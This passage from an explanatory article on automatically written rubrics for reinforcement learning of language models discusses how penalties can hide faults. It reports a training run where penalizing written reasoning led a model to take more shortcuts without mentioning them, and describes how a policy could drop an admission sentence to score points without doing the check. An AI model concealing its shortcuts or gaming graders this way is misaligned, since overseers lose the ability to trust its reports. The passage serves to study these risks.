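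Relaxing criteria can also let real errors go unpenalized. If every rollout incurs a penalty, the method that adjusts both ends of the scale rewrites that penalty to cover only clear violations, which gives GRPO a difference to learn from. But if every answer about a drug contains the same subtle dosing error, the relaxed penalty may no longer cover it.

### Penalties that hide a fault

When a new penalty makes a fault disappear from the scores, the policy may have stopped committing the fault or may only have stopped showing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop doesn't show that the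 model took fewer shortcuts. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The penalty in that run was a mistake and didn't come from an evolving rubric, but a program that writes criteria from rollouts could add a similar penalty as an intended criterion. If bad answers often contain the sentence "I did not check this figure", the program may write a criterion against that sentence. The policy can then earn the points by leaving the sentence out, without checking the figure.

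The danger is smaller when the penalized feature is itself the fault. If a report no longer copies its sources word for word, that fault is gone, although the report may still follow them too closely. A penalty is riskier when the judge can see only a symptom of the fault, such as an admission or an expression of doubt. A developer can test for concealment by checking for the fault another way, such as by recalculating the figures in a sample of answers.

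### Criteria that no person has read

None of these methods has people approve new criteria before they affect the policy, because reviewing them would take too long. OnlineRubrics produces about eight new criteria each time it visits a prompt, or roughly 36,000 in three passes through 1,500 prompts. At one minute each, a person would need 600 hours to read them.

Ding and colleagues' experiments suggest that human-written criteria can help even when people take no part in the training run. In one version, they removed the physicians' rubrics from the rubric writer's reward, so the rubric writer learned only from its own rubrics. The 4-billion-parameter policy still did well on the hard HealthBench prompts, with 34.0% of the points. But its score on a second set of medical questions fell from 56.0% before training to 41.7%, while with the physicians' rubrics it rose to 60.5%. Ding and colleagues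 warn that a policy and a rubric writer built on the same model may reinforce each other's biases.

Errors can also go unnoticed. Rezaei and colleagues print a question about glyoxal, but the criteria shown under it from the previous-policy version are about protecting human neurons. This is probably a layout mistake in the paper. If the program had really attached those criteria to the chemistry question, the judge would still have scored every answer against them.

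Wang and colleagues later had three human annotators check a sample of 200 changes to criteria that HarnessRL had adopted. A majority of the annotators judged that 82.5% of the changes addressed the fault the system had diagnosed. The other 35 changes had also passed the automatic test. The annotators were not asked whether the new criteria were correct. A criterion that rewards "specific to CO2" addresses a gap in the limewater rubric but would teach the policy something false.
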